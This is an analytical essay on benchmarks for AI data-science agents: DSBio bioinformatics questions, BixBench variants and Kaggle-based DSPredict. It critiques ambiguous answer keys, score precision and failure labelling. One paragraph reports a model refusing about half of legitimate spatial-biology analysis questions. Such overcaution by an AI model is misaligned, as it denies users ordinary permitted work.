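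The repetition also makes the DABStep scores in the DSGym paper less precise than one would expect from the number of questions. Shared datasets have the same effect on the DSBio scores.

More general systems still do much worse than the leaders. In *Data Agents*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that a system designed to plan and run many kinds of data analysis scored 94.44 percent on the easy questions and 50.79 percent on the hard ones. The next-best system in their comparison scored 45.24 percent on the hard questions.

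By August 2026, the validated leaderboard was closed to new entries. According to Adyen's *DABStep Leaderboard*, this was because the company expected to launch a second version, DABStep-v2, within weeks. Developers could still submit results to the unvalidated leaderboard, where the organisers do not have to confirm how a system obtained its score.

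## Writing bioinformatics questions with one checkable answer

The hard DABStep questions depend on conventions of the payments business that an outsider would not guess, such as the meaning of an empty field in a fee table. Biology has many more such conventions, which biologists often leave unstated because their colleagues know them. DSBio's 90 bioinformatics questions test whether agents know them. These questions are hard to write because each needs a single answer that a program can check, but competent biologists often analyse the same data differently.

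### The data

Nearly all cells in a person's body contain the same genes, but different types of cell use different ones. A cell that uses a gene copies it into RNA, so biologists count the RNA copies to measure the gene's activity. Older methods gave one average for a whole tissue sample, while single-cell methods measure thousands of cells separately. The result is a gene-expression matrix, with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. Most entries are zero because a cell uses only some of its genes and the measurement misses many RNA copies.

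This invented example covers three breast cells and three genes. LHS and LASP are two types of cell that line the breast's ducts.

| Cell | Donor | Cell type | ESR1 | FOXA1 | GATA3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | LHS | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | A | LASP | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | B | LHS | 3 | 0 | 2 |

An .h5ad file stores the counts, data about each cell and data about each gene separately. Research groups choose their own column names, so an agent has to work out which column holds the cell type, for example.

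Spatial transcriptomics measures gene activity at known positions in a thin slice of tissue. DSBio also includes genetics questions, many of them about eQTLs, which are places in the genome where differences in people's DNA affect how active a gene is.

### From a published study to a question

Nie and colleagues chose studies with data files that anyone can download and that were small enough to load in DSGym's containers. For some questions, the agent has to reproduce a finding from the study. Nie and colleagues turned a finding into a question only if the answer was a definite number or fact that an agent could get from the data alone, without looking at a figure.

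For the other questions, a specialist explored the dataset in a notebook and devised a new analysis. To make the questions difficult, the specialists favoured statistical modelling and combinations of several datasets, and avoided analyses that a ready-made biology package could do in one step.

The specialist who drafted a question also supplied a notebook with the solution. A second specialist then tried to answer the question using only the prompt and the data. If the two answers matched and the question required enough analysis, the team added it to the set. Otherwise, the team discarded it, or revised it and repeated the review until the specialists agreed.

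The paper contains two small inconsistencies. Nie and colleagues mention eight source papers but list seven, and those seven account for all 90 questions, so "eight" is probably a slip. They also report 56 single-cell, 21 genetics and 13 spatial questions, but the larger models' scores fit a split of 58, 21 and 11. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 45.45 percent on spatial questions, which matches 5 out of 11 but no whole number out of 13. Perhaps the authors reclassified two questions.

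A more important concern is that the answer to a question based on a published finding is already in print. One DSBio question is about DNA differences that affect gene activity only after an immune cell is exposed to a stimulus. It asks how often these differences already affect how DNA is packed in unstimulated cells, with four options from 20 to 80 percent. The reference answer, 60 percent, appears in the abstract of the 2018 source paper by Kaur Alasoo and colleagues. Another question asks which cell type best matches the largest cluster of positions in a slice of aorta. The answer is smooth muscle, which a model could guess because it makes up much of the aorta's wall.

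Nie and colleagues describe using their no-data filter on the existing datasets but do not report using it on DSBio. Guessable questions can't be very common in DSBio, since no model answered even half of its 90 questions correctly when given the data. Still, running the filter would have been an easy way to find them.

### A question about gene modules

One single-cell question concerns genes whose activity rises and falls together in endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. The agent must take the 500 genes whose activity varies most, compute the Pearson correlation for every pair, and use hierarchical clustering to arrange the genes in a tree. It then cuts the tree at a height of 0.7 to form modules and reports how many genes the largest one contains. The reference answer is 19.

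Hierarchical clustering starts with each gene in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. A common measure of the distance between two genes is 1 − *r*, which is 0 for genes with identical patterns and 1 for uncorrelated ones. Cutting the tree at 0.7 undoes every merge made at a greater distance. But the question doesn't specify the linkage rule, which defines the distance between groups of several genes. The meaning of the cut depends on that rule.

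| Linkage rule | Condition for genes to share a module at a cut of 0.7 |
|---|---|
| Single | a chain of pairs connects them, and each pair in the chain has *r* of at least 0.3 |
| Average | every merge joined groups with an average *r* of at least 0.3 between their genes |
| Complete | every pair of genes in the module has *r* of at least 0.3 |

The same correlations can therefore give modules of very different sizes. SciPy, a widely used Python library, uses single linkage by default, while the standard clustering function in the language R uses complete linkage, so two competent analysts who accept their software's defaults may get different answers. The question also leaves open how to normalise the counts and whether a strong negative correlation makes two genes close. Both of DSBio's specialists presumably made choices that led to 19, and an agent whose equally valid choices led to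 another number would be marked wrong.

### Scores

The percentages in this table of models from 2024 and 2025 come from Nie and colleagues, and the counts are the whole numbers that fit those percentages.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Correct of 90 | Single-cell (58) | Genetics (21) | Spatial (11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 43.33 | 39 | 26 | 9 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.22 | 38 | 26 | 7 | 5 |
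| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 40.00 | 36 | 24 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 38.89 | 35 | 25 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 38.89 | 35 | 24 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5.1 (none) | 37.78 | 34 | 21 | 7 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.67 | 33 | 22 | 7 | 4 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 34.44 | 31 | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 33.33 | 30 | 24 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 32.22 | 29 | 20 | 7 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.56 | 23 | 16 | 3 | 4 |

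One question separates the top two models, and the standard error of each score is about 5 points, so the ranking is weak evidence of which is better. The 16-question gap between Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B is more likely to reflect a real difference, as is the gap between the large and small models. Qwen3-4B-Instruct answered 6 questions correctly (19 after fine-tuning in DSGym), and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 4 or 5, depending on which of the paper's tables is right.

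Nie and colleagues conclude that even frontier models have a persistent gap in scientific fields, because they score lower on DSBio than on general questions. The models do score lower on DSBio than on QRData, DAEval and the easy DABStep questions, but every model in the table scored higher on DSBio than on the hard DABStep questions. GPT-4o, for instance, answered 33 percent of DSBio questions correctly and 7 percent of the hard DABStep questions. Low DSBio scores alone therefore don't show that biology is especially hard for these models. The specialists deliberately wrote difficult questions, and equally difficult questions about another subject might have produced similar scores.

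### Why the agents failed

The failure analysis is better evidence for a gap in biological knowledge. Nie and colleagues sampled up to 50 failed DSBio attempts for each of four models and labelled 85 to 96 percent of them as domain-grounding errors. On general questions, statistical knowledge and planning errors were the most common. Sampling error is a minor concern because the best models failed only 51 or 52 DSBio questions, so a sample of 50 would include nearly all their failures.

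The labels were the same five as for the general questions. Suppose that an agent has to find genes whose activity differs between patients and healthy people in single-cell data. It could make any of these errors:

- **Domain-grounding error:** it treats values that the researchers have already normalised as raw counts.
- **Statistical knowledge error:** it treats thousands of cells from one patient as independent observations.
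- **Planning error:** it fits a slow model for every gene when a quick filter would remove most of them.
- **Instruction-following error:** it gives a gene's database number when the question asks for its name.
- **Coding error:** its program sorts the genes in the wrong direction.

The definition of a domain-grounding error excludes general misunderstandings and common programming mistakes, but the boundary is still unclear. For example, an agent that treats cells from one patient as independent makes a statistical error, but it also misses something that anyone who works with single-cell data should know. The labels depend on such judgments, and the paper does not report whether a second person independently labelled the same failures.

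One of GPT-5.1's failures fits the label well. The question was which of the genes ESR1, FOXA1 and GATA3 was most active in LHS cells compared with LASP cells. The agent defined the two groups using columns named "LHS_sub" and "LASP_sub", which hold subtypes within each group. The cell types themselves are in another column of the same file, "author_cell_type". The agent answered GATA3 instead of ESR1. A specialist would probably have looked for the main cell-type column first.

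A failure by Claude Sonnet 4 is harder to classify. It had to rank genes in goblet cells, which produce mucus in the gut, by how specific their activity was to the ileum, the last part of the small intestine. The formula compared the ileum's goblet cells with "others". The agent took this to mean all cells other than goblet cells, so it found genes typical of goblet cells anywhere in the gut. The reference solution compared the ileum's goblet cells with those from the colon and rectum. That interpretation makes more sense for this kind of score, but the question could have stated it in a few words. Nie and colleagues label the failure both an instruction-following and a domain-grounding error.

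Some of the difference between DSBio and the general questions may come from how errors are labelled. When an agent chose the wrong order of steps in the *Titanic* age question, the DSGym paper called it an instruction-following error. A similar misreading of a loosely worded biology question will usually involve a biological concept, so it is likely to be labelled a domain-grounding error.

The DSGym paper also attributes the biological failures to agents knowing too little about the field's methods and software. Agents often write a complicated algorithm from scratch when an installed library already provides it, and they mishandle features of biological data such as its many zeros. This explanation is plausible, but the specialists had deliberately favoured questions that needed little specialist software, which may have encouraged agents to write their own code.

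### The missing blood cells

One question asks how much gene activity differs between blood and lung in a dataset of immune cells. The agent must take the 1,000 most variable genes and convert each tissue's counts into proportions that add up to 1. If *P*ᵢ and *Q*ᵢ are the two tissues' proportions for gene *i* and *M*ᵢ is their average, the Jensen–Shannon distance is

√(½ Σ *P*ᵢ log(*P*ᵢ/*M*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *Q*ᵢ log(*Q*ᵢ/*M*ᵢ))

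It is 0 when the two tissues have identical proportions, and it grows as they diverge.

Qwen3-Coder 480B loaded the file and found cells from the spleen, the small intestine, the lung and two groups of lymph nodes. No cells were labelled "blood", so the agent used the lymph node cells instead and answered 0.1761. The reference answer is 0.0668, because the specialists had substituted the spleen cells. Nie and colleagues call the agent's choice a domain-grounding error and describe the spleen as a common stand-in for blood.

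The spleen is a closer substitute for blood than lymph nodes are, because it filters blood rather than lymph, so a biologist would be more likely to choose it. But a careful analyst would report that the file contains no blood cells and ask what to do, and DSGym would mark that response as wrong. To get the reference answer, an agent has to guess that the question's author wanted a substitute and then pick the same one.

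Choosing the spleen might not be enough either, because the question doesn't specify the base of the logarithm. Switching from natural logarithms to base 2 multiplies the distance by about 1.2. If the reference solution used natural logarithms, the same analysis in base 2 would give 0.0802.

The two-specialist review should have caught this. For the question to pass, the second specialist, working only from the prompt and the data, had to notice that the label was missing, choose the spleen and get the same number. This could happen if the convention is strong enough. However, the team could also revise a question and review it again until the specialists agreed, and the paper doesn't report how often they agreed on the first attempt. If they settled on the spleen during revision, they should have added it to the question.

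### How often specialists agree

Results from a similar set of questions suggest that experts' first answers may often differ from the answer key. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biological data, had six specialists answer all 159 questions in SpatialBench, its test of spatial biology, using only the prompts and the data. According to LatchBio's *Human Verification of SpatialBench*, they matched the answer key on 94 questions, or 59 percent.

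Some of the mismatches came from rushed work, since each specialist had to solve five or six problems a day. The company therefore gave the 65 failed questions to new specialists with more time, who matched the key on 21 of them. It also gave them 10 questions that had already passed, and they matched the key on only 8. So even when one specialist has matched the key without help, another may not, although 10 questions are too few to estimate how often this happens.

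In one mismatch, neither the specialist nor the answer key was in error. The question was whether two genes are active in the same bone-rich parts of a tissue. The specialist found a correlation of 0.85 and the key gave 0.62, but both values led to the same biological conclusion. The correlation depended heavily on how the analyst normalised the counts.

LatchBio kept the 115 questions that at least one specialist had matched. Models scored 11.6 points higher on these on average, and their ranking stayed the same. Part of the rise may have come from removing questions that were hard but fair. DSBio's review should have removed or repaired questions on which its two specialists disagreed, so the set is probably in better condition than SpatialBench was before this check. But the review would have missed any question on which both specialists happened to make the same unstated choice.

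### Bioinformatics agents in late 2026

BixBench, a test in which agents analyse data from real biological studies, shows how much the wording of questions can affect scores. In the first run by FutureHouse, a research organisation that helped create the test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 17 percent of the open questions correctly and GPT-4o 9 percent. By February 2026, the best agents were still failing about half the questions.

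Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) examined these failures and found that agents sometimes lacked biological knowledge. For example, they confused genes that had become more active with genes that had become less active. But other questions were ambiguous, and some reference answers were wrong. One question didn't specify whether "benign" genetic variants included those classed as "likely benign". Some reference solutions applied a method designed for raw counts to already normalised data.

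Phylo then selected 50 questions, with corrections where necessary, and published them as BixBench-Verified-50. The table gives each agent's accuracy in percent.

| Agent | Full BixBench | BixBench-Verified-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Biomni Lab | 52.2 | 88.7 |
| Edison Analysis | 42.4 | 78.0 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 39.5 | 65.3 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK (GPT-5.2) | 38.5 | 61.3 |

Phylo's staff decided which questions to correct, and Phylo makes Biomni Lab, the agent with the highest scores. This is a reason for caution about Biomni Lab's lead, but it doesn't explain as well why competitors' agents gained 23 to 36 points.

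Newer models do well on the corrected set without a specialised product. In *Putting AI agents to the test with Galaxy*, Qiu, Lyra and Goecks (2026) ran four models on it, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Agents that wrote their own code averaged 87.2 percent on this set and 86.7 percent on CompBioBench, a separate set of 100 computational biology problems. The remaining errors typically combined missing biological knowledge with technical mistakes. In one task, most agents struggled to find the odd one out among 10 sequence files because they didn't know which analyses would help and made mistakes running the ones they chose.

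Zhang reports an even higher score in *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50*. GPT-5.5, with web access and a library of written instructions for biological analyses, answered 49 of the 50 questions correctly. The one miss resembles the blood question. The agent had to correlate gene activity with how essential each gene is to a cell, using a file in which a more negative score means a more essential gene. It computed the correlations correctly from the scores in the file, but the reference answer required reversing the sign of those scores first.

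Written instructions also made a large difference on the original BixBench. The DeepAutonomy Team's *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) gives results for a system of several cooperating agents. With Kimi K2.6 as the underlying model, the system answered 169 of 205 questions correctly, or 82.4 percent. With GPT-5.4, it scored 79.0 percent with its full set of instructions and 42.4 percent with none. The effect resembles Ye's result on DABStep, where models did much better once they could look up each fee rule. Many domain-grounding errors may therefore be easy to fix, since a developer can write down a field's conventions without retraining the model.

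The developers' audit of BixBench also found that some official answers depend on steps that appear only in the original analyst's notebook. A system can match those answers only by making the same choices, so a high score on the original test may partly reflect familiarity with its conventions.

Two newer tests deal with unstated choices in different ways. Anthropic's BioMysteryBench asks for facts that its makers know without having to analyze the data. For example, an agent may receive sequencing files from 12 samples and have to identify which genes the experimenters had suppressed in some of them. The agent can use any method, and a correct answer counts even if the agent made unusual choices. Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026) leaderboard for 5 November 2026 lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 81.1 percent, GPT-6.1 Sol at 79.6 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 79.3 percent. The failure counts imply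 a set of 90 tasks, the same size as DSBio, so these differences are too small to rank the three. When models failed, they usually gave a confident wrong answer.

*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and puts the method in the prompt. Each of the 20 tasks names the tools, settings and comparisons from a published study, and the agent must carry out the whole analysis from raw data. The researchers explain that an agent could otherwise choose a valid alternative and score poorly. The drawback is that the test doesn't measure whether agents can choose a suitable method themselves.

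These longer analyses remain difficult. As of October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led the leaderboard for Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026) with an average score of 0.523, meaning that about half of its output files were close enough to the published ones to preserve their main biological meaning. In Koch and colleagues' original comparison of 13 models, the average score fell to 0.10 on tasks with more than 100 gigabytes of raw data. The weakest attempts often stopped too early or repeated a failing step.

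Some failures in late 2026 reflect developers' restrictions on what their models will do in biology rather than the models' ability. In LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*, Claude Fable 5.1 refused 49.3 percent of the time on the verified SpatialBench questions under one scaffold and less often under another. Vals AI counts refusals as failures, so its scores can understate what a model knows about biology.

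## Testing agents on Kaggle competitions

DSGym includes 92 Kaggle competitions, called DSPredict. An agent's predictions only have to come close to hidden values, which are usually recorded facts, such as whether a passenger survived. This mostly avoids a problem with the general analysis and biology questions, which depend on reference answers that someone had to work out, some of them disputable. Kaggle leaderboards also show how well hundreds or thousands of human teams did on the same task, so agents can be compared with people, which the question sets don't allow.

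### From 276 competitions to 92

Nie and colleagues wrote a crawler that collected the descriptions and data files of archived competitions through Kaggle's public interface. They limited it to competitions from 2017 onward that still accept submissions, which gave them 276. They then kept a competition only if it met these conditions:

- participants submit their predictions as a CSV file
- the data take up less than 15 gigabytes
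- it is a machine-learning problem, and not a security puzzle or a contest to write the shortest program
- it has a leaderboard
- it requires real modelling work
- its description is clear enough for someone to solve it.

They also avoided most competitions that were already in MLEBench-Lite, the 22 competitions DSGym takes from an earlier test.

The authors describe the whole pipeline as automated, but they don't explain how they applied rules that call for judgment, such as "requires real modelling work". They also didn't apply the size limit strictly, since they list one image competition at 16 gigabytes.

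Of the 38 Easy competitions, 36 come from Kaggle's Playground Series, which offers practice problems with small tables. The other two are *Titanic* and a competition on house prices. The remaining 54 competitions form the Hard split. Their tasks include finding pneumonia in chest X-rays, forecasting restaurant visits and predicting how single cells respond to drugs. Six of the Hard competitions are about American college basketball tournaments.

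### Why late submissions matter

Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret after a competition ends. A researcher who wants to score an agent on an old competition can upload the agent's predictions to Kaggle, if the competition still accepts them, or build a new test from the public data. Nie and colleagues chose the first option for DSGym. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI had chosen the second for *MLE-bench*, the larger test from which MLEBench-Lite comes. They selected 75 competitions and, where the original test answers were unavailable, set aside part of the public training file, usually 10 percent, as a new test set. MLE-bench scores the predictions on the user's own computer and compares them with a copy of the human leaderboard.

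Uploading predictions to Kaggle makes the comparison with people more exact, because the agent and the human teams predict the same hidden values. Rebuilding a test can also introduce errors. The known problems listed in OpenAI's *mle bench* repository include a chemistry competition that lacks the structures of its test molecules and a speech competition whose test set repeats voices from the training data, although the two sets were supposed to have different voices. DSPredict-Hard includes both competitions, but Kaggle scores the agents on the original tests.

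Another weakness of a rebuilt test is that its answers come from a public file, which a model may have seen in training. Chan and colleagues found that an early version of GPT-4 could continue the *Titanic* file from its first few rows. Kaggle's own hidden answers are generally safer, but in some DSPredict competitions they are public historical facts, such as who survived the *Titanic* or who won past basketball tournaments.

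The drawback is that the tests depend on Kaggle, which could stop accepting late uploads at any time, whereas MLE-bench needs no uploads. Nie and colleagues thank Kaggle's staff for access to resources for their evaluation, and a team without such help might take longer to repeat the tests.

Nie and colleagues also say that DSPredict-Hard differs from MLEBench-Lite in having newer competitions. But they checked for overlap only with the 22 competitions in MLEBench-Lite. At least four Hard competitions are also in the full MLE-bench: the two above, plus one on the stability of RNA vaccines and one on telling icebergs from ships.

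### From a leaderboard rank to a medal

DSPredict uses four measures. A submission is valid if the file exists and has the right column names and number of rows. It is above the median if it beats the median score on the human leaderboard. Its percentile is the share of other submissions that it beats. It earns a medal if its rank would have earned one in the original competition, under MLE-bench's thresholds.

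The iceberg competition shows how hard it is to win a medal. It had 3,330 teams, according to *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026). Under Kaggle's rules for large competitions, the top 333 earn at least bronze and the top 166 at least silver. Gold goes to the top 10 teams plus one more for every 500 that took part, which here means the top 16.

The metric in that competition was log loss. If *y*ᵢ is 1 for an iceberg and 0 for a ship, and *p*ᵢ is the predicted probability of an iceberg, the log loss over *n* images is

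−(1/*n*) Σ [*y*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*ᵢ)]

Lower scores are better, and a participant who answered 50 percent for every image would score 0.693. The team in 16th place scored 0.11374, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 89 percent on geometric average.

Medals are a noisy measure because many teams may have nearly the same score. *MLE-World* (2026) gives the extreme example of a cactus recognition competition in which 150 teams had a perfect score of 1. An agent that scored 0.99996 would beat 87.7 percent of the field but win no medal. In the same study, one agent won gold twice as often as another but had a mean percentile about 10 points lower. Nie and colleagues leave out medals for the Easy competitions because the top scores are too close together.

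### Valid files and few medals

The table shows Nie and colleagues' results for models from 2025, based on Kaggle's private scores. Results are in percent, except in the "Easy percentile" column, which gives a mean percentile.

| Model | Hard valid | Hard above median | Hard medal | Easy percentile | Easy above median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 85.7 | 14.3 | 4.8 | 60.4 | 75.0 |
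| GPT-5.1 (medium) | 81.0 | 7.1 | 4.8 | 55.7 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5.1 (none) | 69.0 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 45.7 | 41.7 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 52.4 | 2.4 | 0 | 53.5 | 52.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.4 | 4.8 | 0 | 49.0 | 52.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.7 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 44.4 | 36.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.2 | 7.1 | 2.4 | 30.9 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 66.7 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 42.9 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 64.3 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 42.9 | 33.3 |
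| Kimi K2 Instruct | 69.0 | 0 | 0 | 43.9 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 40.5 | 0 | 0 | 28.2 | 5.4 |

On the Hard split, GPT-5.1 at its highest reasoning setting usually produced a usable file but beat the median in only one in seven competitions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat it in about one in twenty and won no medals. Kimi K2, which had the highest score on DSBio, never beat the median.

Nie and colleagues appear to have scored only 42 of the 54 Hard competitions. GPT-5.1's percentages match 36, 6 and 2 out of 42, while no whole number out of 54 gives 85.7 or 4.8 percent. If so, the best medal rate in the table represents two medals and each 2.4 percent rate represents one, so a one-medal difference between two models is almost no evidence that one is better.

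Two of the percentages don't correspond to a whole number of competitions out of 42. The 10.3 percent above the median for GPT-5.1 without reasoning may be 3 out of its 29 valid submissions. Three out of 42 would be 7.1 percent, the same as at the medium setting. The 5.9 percent for Qwen3-Coder has no such explanation. DSGym doesn't identify the competitions left out or explain why they were omitted, so readers can't tell whether the missing 12 were unusually difficult.

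The Easy percentiles need a correction too. *ADAPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, 2026), a later study that uses DSPredict, multiplies DSGym's percentiles by the share of valid submissions, which implies that the published averages leave out failed attempts. The correction matters most for GPT-5, which failed to produce a valid file in a quarter of the Easy competitions. Counting those failures as zero lowers its percentile from 53.5 to about 40, below Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 49.

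### Reasoning effort

More reasoning helped GPT-5.1 much more in the Kaggle competitions than on the hard DABStep questions, where it gained just over a point. On the Easy split, its percentile rose from 45.7 with no reasoning to 60.4 at the high setting, and the number of competitions in which it beat the median rose from 15 to 27 out of 36. On the Hard split, its valid submissions rose from 29 to 36. It also beat the median in three more Hard competitions and won one more medal, but those gains are too small to mean much.

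In their announcement, Nie and colleagues conclude that persistence in tuning and checking currently matters more than the number of parameters. Comparing GPT-5.1 at different reasoning settings shows that reasoning helps a given model. It can't show that reasoning matters more than size, because the model is the same at every setting and OpenAI doesn't publish its size. GPT-5 also did much worse than GPT-5.1 on the Hard split when both were set to medium, so factors other than the reasoning setting also matter a lot.

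### Simplicity bias

Nie and colleagues attribute the gap between valid and competitive submissions to what they call simplicity bias, the tendency of agents to stop at the first simple solution that works. The gap alone is weak evidence for this, since an agent that worked hard but lacked skill would produce the same numbers. Records of what the agents did are more informative, and Nie and colleagues describe two attempts by GPT-5.1 at the medium setting.

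In the first, the agent had to find the cars in street photographs and give each one's position and rotation in three dimensions. It first computed the median position and rotation of all the cars in the training data, and found that the median photograph contained 11 cars. It then tried to count the cars in each picture with the image library OpenCV, but the library was not installed. After two cruder ways of counting also failed, the agent stopped using the images and predicted 11 identical cars in the median position for each of the 2,021 test photographs. The file was valid and beat 4.57 percent of the other submissions.

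Nie and colleagues classify this failure as an environment restriction, but the missing library explains only a small part of it. The agent wanted cv2 to count connected regions in a set of mask images, and SciPy, which DSGym's analysis prompts list as useful, can also do this. More importantly, the plan was probably wrong. The task asks for all *unmasked* vehicles, so the masks mark cars that participants should ignore. Counting the masked regions would have given the wrong number even with cv2, which fits the near-zero correlation the agent found between masked area and number of cars.

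A good solution would have needed a neural network trained on the photographs, but the agent never tried to train one. Whether it could have depends on which deep-learning libraries and graphics processors were available, and the DSGym paper specifies neither. Running the same attempt again with cv2 installed would show how much the restriction hurt the result. Even the fallback seems careless, since one variable in the simplified published code supplies both an angle of rotation and the vertical position.

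The second attempt was more sensible. The agent had to forecast daily visits to about 145,000 Wikipedia pages over 62 days. The metric was the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, which for *n* forecasts *F*ᵢ and true values *A*ᵢ is

(1/*n*) Σ |*F*ᵢ − *A*ᵢ| / ((|*A*ᵢ| + |*F*ᵢ|)/2)

with a term counted as zero if both values are zero. The agent held back the last 62 days of its data and compared several simple forecasts on them.

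| Forecast | Error |
|---|---|
| last known value | 0.462 |
| mean of the last 30 days | 0.461 |
| repeat of the weekly pattern | 0.416 |
| median of the last 30 days | 0.404 |

The median probably beat the mean because a page may get a burst of visits for a day or two, which raises the mean for a month but hardly moves the median. The agent submitted the median and reached a percentile of 51.33, slightly better than half the field.

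Nie and colleagues call this a low-effort heuristic, but in their commentary they also praise the agent for testing its options and describe the median as more robust than complicated models. Both descriptions are partly right. A simple method that beats half the human entries is a good start, and the agent had evidence for choosing it. But the agent compared the median only with other simple rules. Although it had up to 10 hours, it never fitted a model combining the median with the weekly pattern, even though its own results suggested that both were useful.

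### Technical failures

The researchers sorted attempts by three models into four groups: environment restrictions, outdated code, low-effort heuristics and a remainder that includes successful runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most attempts in the first group on the Hard split, with 37. The restrictions were mainly timeouts and attempts to install libraries. Since the model submitted valid files in 71.4 percent of the competitions, most of those 37 attempts must have ended with a usable file, as the one with the cars did.

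Claude made almost no errors from outdated code, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3 235B made more. A typical error was passing early_stopping_rounds to LightGBM, a popular library for making predictions from tables. Current versions no longer accept this argument, but many old Kaggle notebooks contain it, so a model may well have learned it there. An agent can fix such an error in one line, but Nie and colleagues observe that agents often respond to technical trouble by switching to a simpler method.

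This makes the groups hard to separate. If a library is missing and the agent then predicts the median for everything, the attempt belongs in both the first and third groups, so the counts can't show how many failures a better-equipped container would have prevented.

Results from MLE-bench suggest that the scaffold also affects how soon an agent stops. Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o in three scaffolds, with 24 hours for each competition. The model won medals in 8.7 percent of competitions with AIDE, which keeps prompting it for improvements until time runs out or it has tried 500 solutions. With OpenHands, whose agent follows the same CodeAct design as DSGym's default scaffold, it won medals in 4.4 percent and often stopped early, sometimes within minutes. Part of the apparent simplicity bias of models in DSGym may therefore come from a loop that lets them stop at any point.

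### How hard the Hard split is

Chan and colleagues rated each MLE-bench competition by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. Low means under 2 hours, medium 2 to 10 hours and high more than 10. Nie and colleagues put the Playground Series and two famous beginners' problems in their Easy split and everything else that passed the filter in their Hard split, without estimating how long a solution would take.

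As a result, at least five of the 54 Hard competitions are introductory. In Digit Recognizer, agents identify digits in small images from MNIST, a dataset that machine-learning courses have used for decades. Spaceship Titanic is a fictional variation on the *Titanic* problem. The others are a text-classification exercise called "nlp-getting-started", a practice problem on store sales and a house-price competition for people taking Kaggle's online course. The house-price competition uses the same housing data as the one in the Easy split.

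When the answers to a beginners' task are public, some participants upload perfect files, and a model that doesn't use the answers can't reach the top ranks. Beating the median is probably easier, because many entries come from people who are just learning. The reverse may hold for the basketball tournaments, where luck affects the ranking and the original participants had to predict games before they were played.

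Nie and colleagues report only averages over the whole split, so readers can't recompute the scores without the introductory competitions. Excluding these competitions might lower the valid rates, since simple tables and small images cause fewer technical problems than 12 gigabytes of sensor data.

### Published winning solutions

When a Kaggle competition ends, the best teams often post their code and a description of their methods. A model trained on these posts may have learned which approach won. Nie and colleagues argue that newer competitions reduce this risk, and point to several from 2024 and 2025. But most of the Hard competitions date from 2017 to 2020, long before developers collected the training text for the tested models.

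The no-data filter can't help here because the agent always needs the files to make predictions. Chan and colleagues used three other checks on MLE-bench. They compared submitted code with the top 50 public notebooks for each competition and found no plagiarism among the medal-winning submissions. They measured how familiar GPT-4o's underlying model was with each competition's page and most popular discussion posts, and found no link between familiarity and performance. Finally, they rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the competitions hard to recognise. GPT-4o's medal rate was 8.4 percent with the new descriptions and 8.5 percent with the old ones.

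These checks are reassuring about GPT-4o in 2024, but the result may not hold for later models, because a stronger model is better able to carry out a strategy it remembers. Chan and colleagues make no guarantee about future models.

The low scores on DSPredict-Hard limit the concern that models are relying on remembered solutions. If the models knew the winning solutions, they seldom managed to use them. A high score in the future would be harder to interpret, because it could come from modelling skill, memory or both. A practitioner might not care which, since knowing what worked on similar problems is useful. But a new dataset from a laboratory or a company has no published winning solution for a model to remember.

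### AdaPRA, a supervised agent with a lasting workspace

DSGym gives every attempt a fresh container, so a second attempt at the same competition starts from scratch. In October 2026, Naik and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft tested whether an agent does better if it can build on its earlier work and a second model reviews it along the way. They call the method AdaPRA.

The agent is Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open-weight model with 80 billion parameters. It makes five attempts at each competition, using a terminal and a file editor. Its files, including notes, features, trained models and its own validation results, stay in place between attempts. Only the conversation resets, and each new attempt begins with summaries of the earlier attempts.

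The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, pauses the agent every 10 turns in the Easy competitions and every 20 in the Hard ones, and again when the agent tries to finish. It can read the agent's files but not change them, and it runs its own code in a separate folder to check the agent's work. It estimates the probability that the work meets each criterion on a written list, and how much that criterion matters at that stage. The agent receives only the criteria that score at least 0.5 for importance and below 0.6 for the probability of being met, along with suggested fixes. Neither model receives any Kaggle scores.

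To write the criteria, the researchers had the agent work alone on the 38 Easy competitions, five times each. Claude then compared the best and worst attempts at each competition and noted behaviour that might explain the difference. It compiled 17 criteria from 519 of these observations, such as comparing the first working model with at least one stronger type of model. The researchers added two more about the use of earlier attempts. The reviewer can also add criteria during a competition. For the house-price competition, it added a check on whether the predictions varied much less than real prices.

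In the speech competition, where the agent had to sort voice clips into 12 commands, the reviewer caught an error in a file path. The error made every test clip load as silence, so the agent answered "unknown" for all 158,538 of them. The submission had the right format, and nothing in the output indicated a problem. DSGym would have counted it as valid. The reviewer noticed that the predicted probabilities were identical for every clip, traced this to the path and told the agent how to fix it.

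The table gives results in percent, using the best of the five attempts at each competition. The percentile columns are means. Naik and colleagues count a competition without a valid submission as zero and divide by all 38 or 54 competitions.

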